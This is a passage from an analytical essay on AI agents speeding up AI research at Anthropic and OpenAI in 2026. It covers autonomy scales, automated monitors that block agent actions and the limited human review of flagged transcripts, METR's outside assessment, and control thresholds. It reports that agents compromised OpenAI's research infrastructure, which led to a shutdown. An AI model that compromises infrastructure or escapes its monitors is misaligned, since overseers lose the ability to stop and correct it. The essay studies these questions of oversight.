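The word "leads" suggests more than the definition supports, because the scale applies to one task at a time. Every task in the company could reach AL4 while people still wrote every prompt and chose every project. AL5, by contrast, would include setting at least some priorities, because Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as AI identifying a problem, working out what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without a person.

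Still, the rise to 26% probably shifted some decisions about priorities from people to Claude. For example, a researcher might once have given Claude ten small tasks one at a time, choosing each new task after seeing the previous result. If a single prompt now covers all ten, the researcher still picks the project, but Claude makes the nine later choices about what to do next.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models, using Slack messages and other internal records. Staff who have become used to Claude may write "Claude did this" about work they would once have described in more detail. The scale also has discrete levels, so a modest improvement can move a lot of work across the AL4 threshold.

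In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from that month, and the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. People at Anthropic can set the rules for stopping agents, but other software makes almost all of the individual stops. These figures don't show whether anyone could halt all 30,000 agents quickly.

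### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The phrase "can carry out" does not specify a success rate or how much help the system gets. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than tasks of a few days.

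OpenAI also used another Epoch AI scheme to sort the text its agents produced by research phase, from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest category at the start, and technical help and monitoring training runs increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

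That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weaker support than it looks because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could write a one-page plan that determined a month's work, and planning would still be a tiny share of the total output.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. It describes the AI intern as a layer around human researchers, who decide what needs doing while agents take on bounded pieces of the work. On that reading, OpenAI's research looks much like a collection of services.

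OpenAI has also carried out part of the third test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training runs. This showed that it could stop a large part of the whole system once it knew there was a problem.

Keeping work stopped was harder. In August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing power used for training models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%. Researchers seem to have made the switch themselves, since they found other uses for idle machines. A limit on one model can therefore leave the overall research effort running at nearly the same speed.

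### Good engineering and rejected papers

Both companies were describing their own staff and products. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides an outside check. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

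Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. In these tasks the paper already contains the answer, whereas research on an open question requires someone to judge which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything.

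These two cases count against the idea that enough competent parts automatically produce a competent researcher. If engineering had been the only obstacle, the authors would probably have accepted the work. But two cases are very few, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since July.

### The outside assessment of Anthropic

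On 5 November, METR published a larger outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

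Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from their use of AI as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He also relayed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

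Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 gives a rough idea of how much of the process the agents had reached. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

With *k* at 12 and *S* at 1.9, *p* is about 52%. Even infinitely fast agents would then raise the overall speed only to about 2.1 times the old rate, unless they also took over some of the other half of the work, such as choosing experiments. The comparison is crude because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, while the 1.9 covers a year in which most of the work used weaker models. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which suggests that the other half won't stay fixed.

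METR's result may also apply only to some kinds of ability. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. Outsiders can't check this much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the missing details would also show which decisions the agents were making.

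### What each description can claim

The evidence strongly supports Drexler on one point. AI has sped up AI research considerably, and there is no sign of a single agent rewriting itself. People at both companies choose the projects, agents do the individual tasks, and staff use the results to train new models, which is close to what he described in 2019. The empty top level of Anthropic's scale and the two rejected results can also be cited in support of the automation description.

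| Test | Port of Bun, May 2026 | Research at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | What one general agent would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is stored | In Sumner's instructions and the guide he approved | Apparently in people's plans and prompts | In a plan that agents keep and revise |
| Who sets priorities | Sumner | People choose projects, and agents increasingly choose the order of work within them | Agents start and drop projects |
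| Who can stop the whole | Sumner | The company, if it notices in time | Possibly still the company |

The direction of change gives some support to the general-agent description. In six months, the share of work that Claude did from a high-level prompt rose from almost nothing to a quarter. If prompts keep covering more, eventually a person will ask for a better model and agents will decide everything else. Each of those agents could be as small and bounded as today's. Together they would still count as a general agent by the second test, though only within AI research.

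Part of the appeal of Drexler's model was that progress without a self-improving agent should be easier to control. His success on the first point doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic warns that AI's growing role in research could make increasingly capable systems harder to understand and control, and this could happen however the work is divided. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

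Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It applies when progress is, or should soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Neither condition in the policy requires a single agent to do the research, so a laboratory could meet both using only bounded services.
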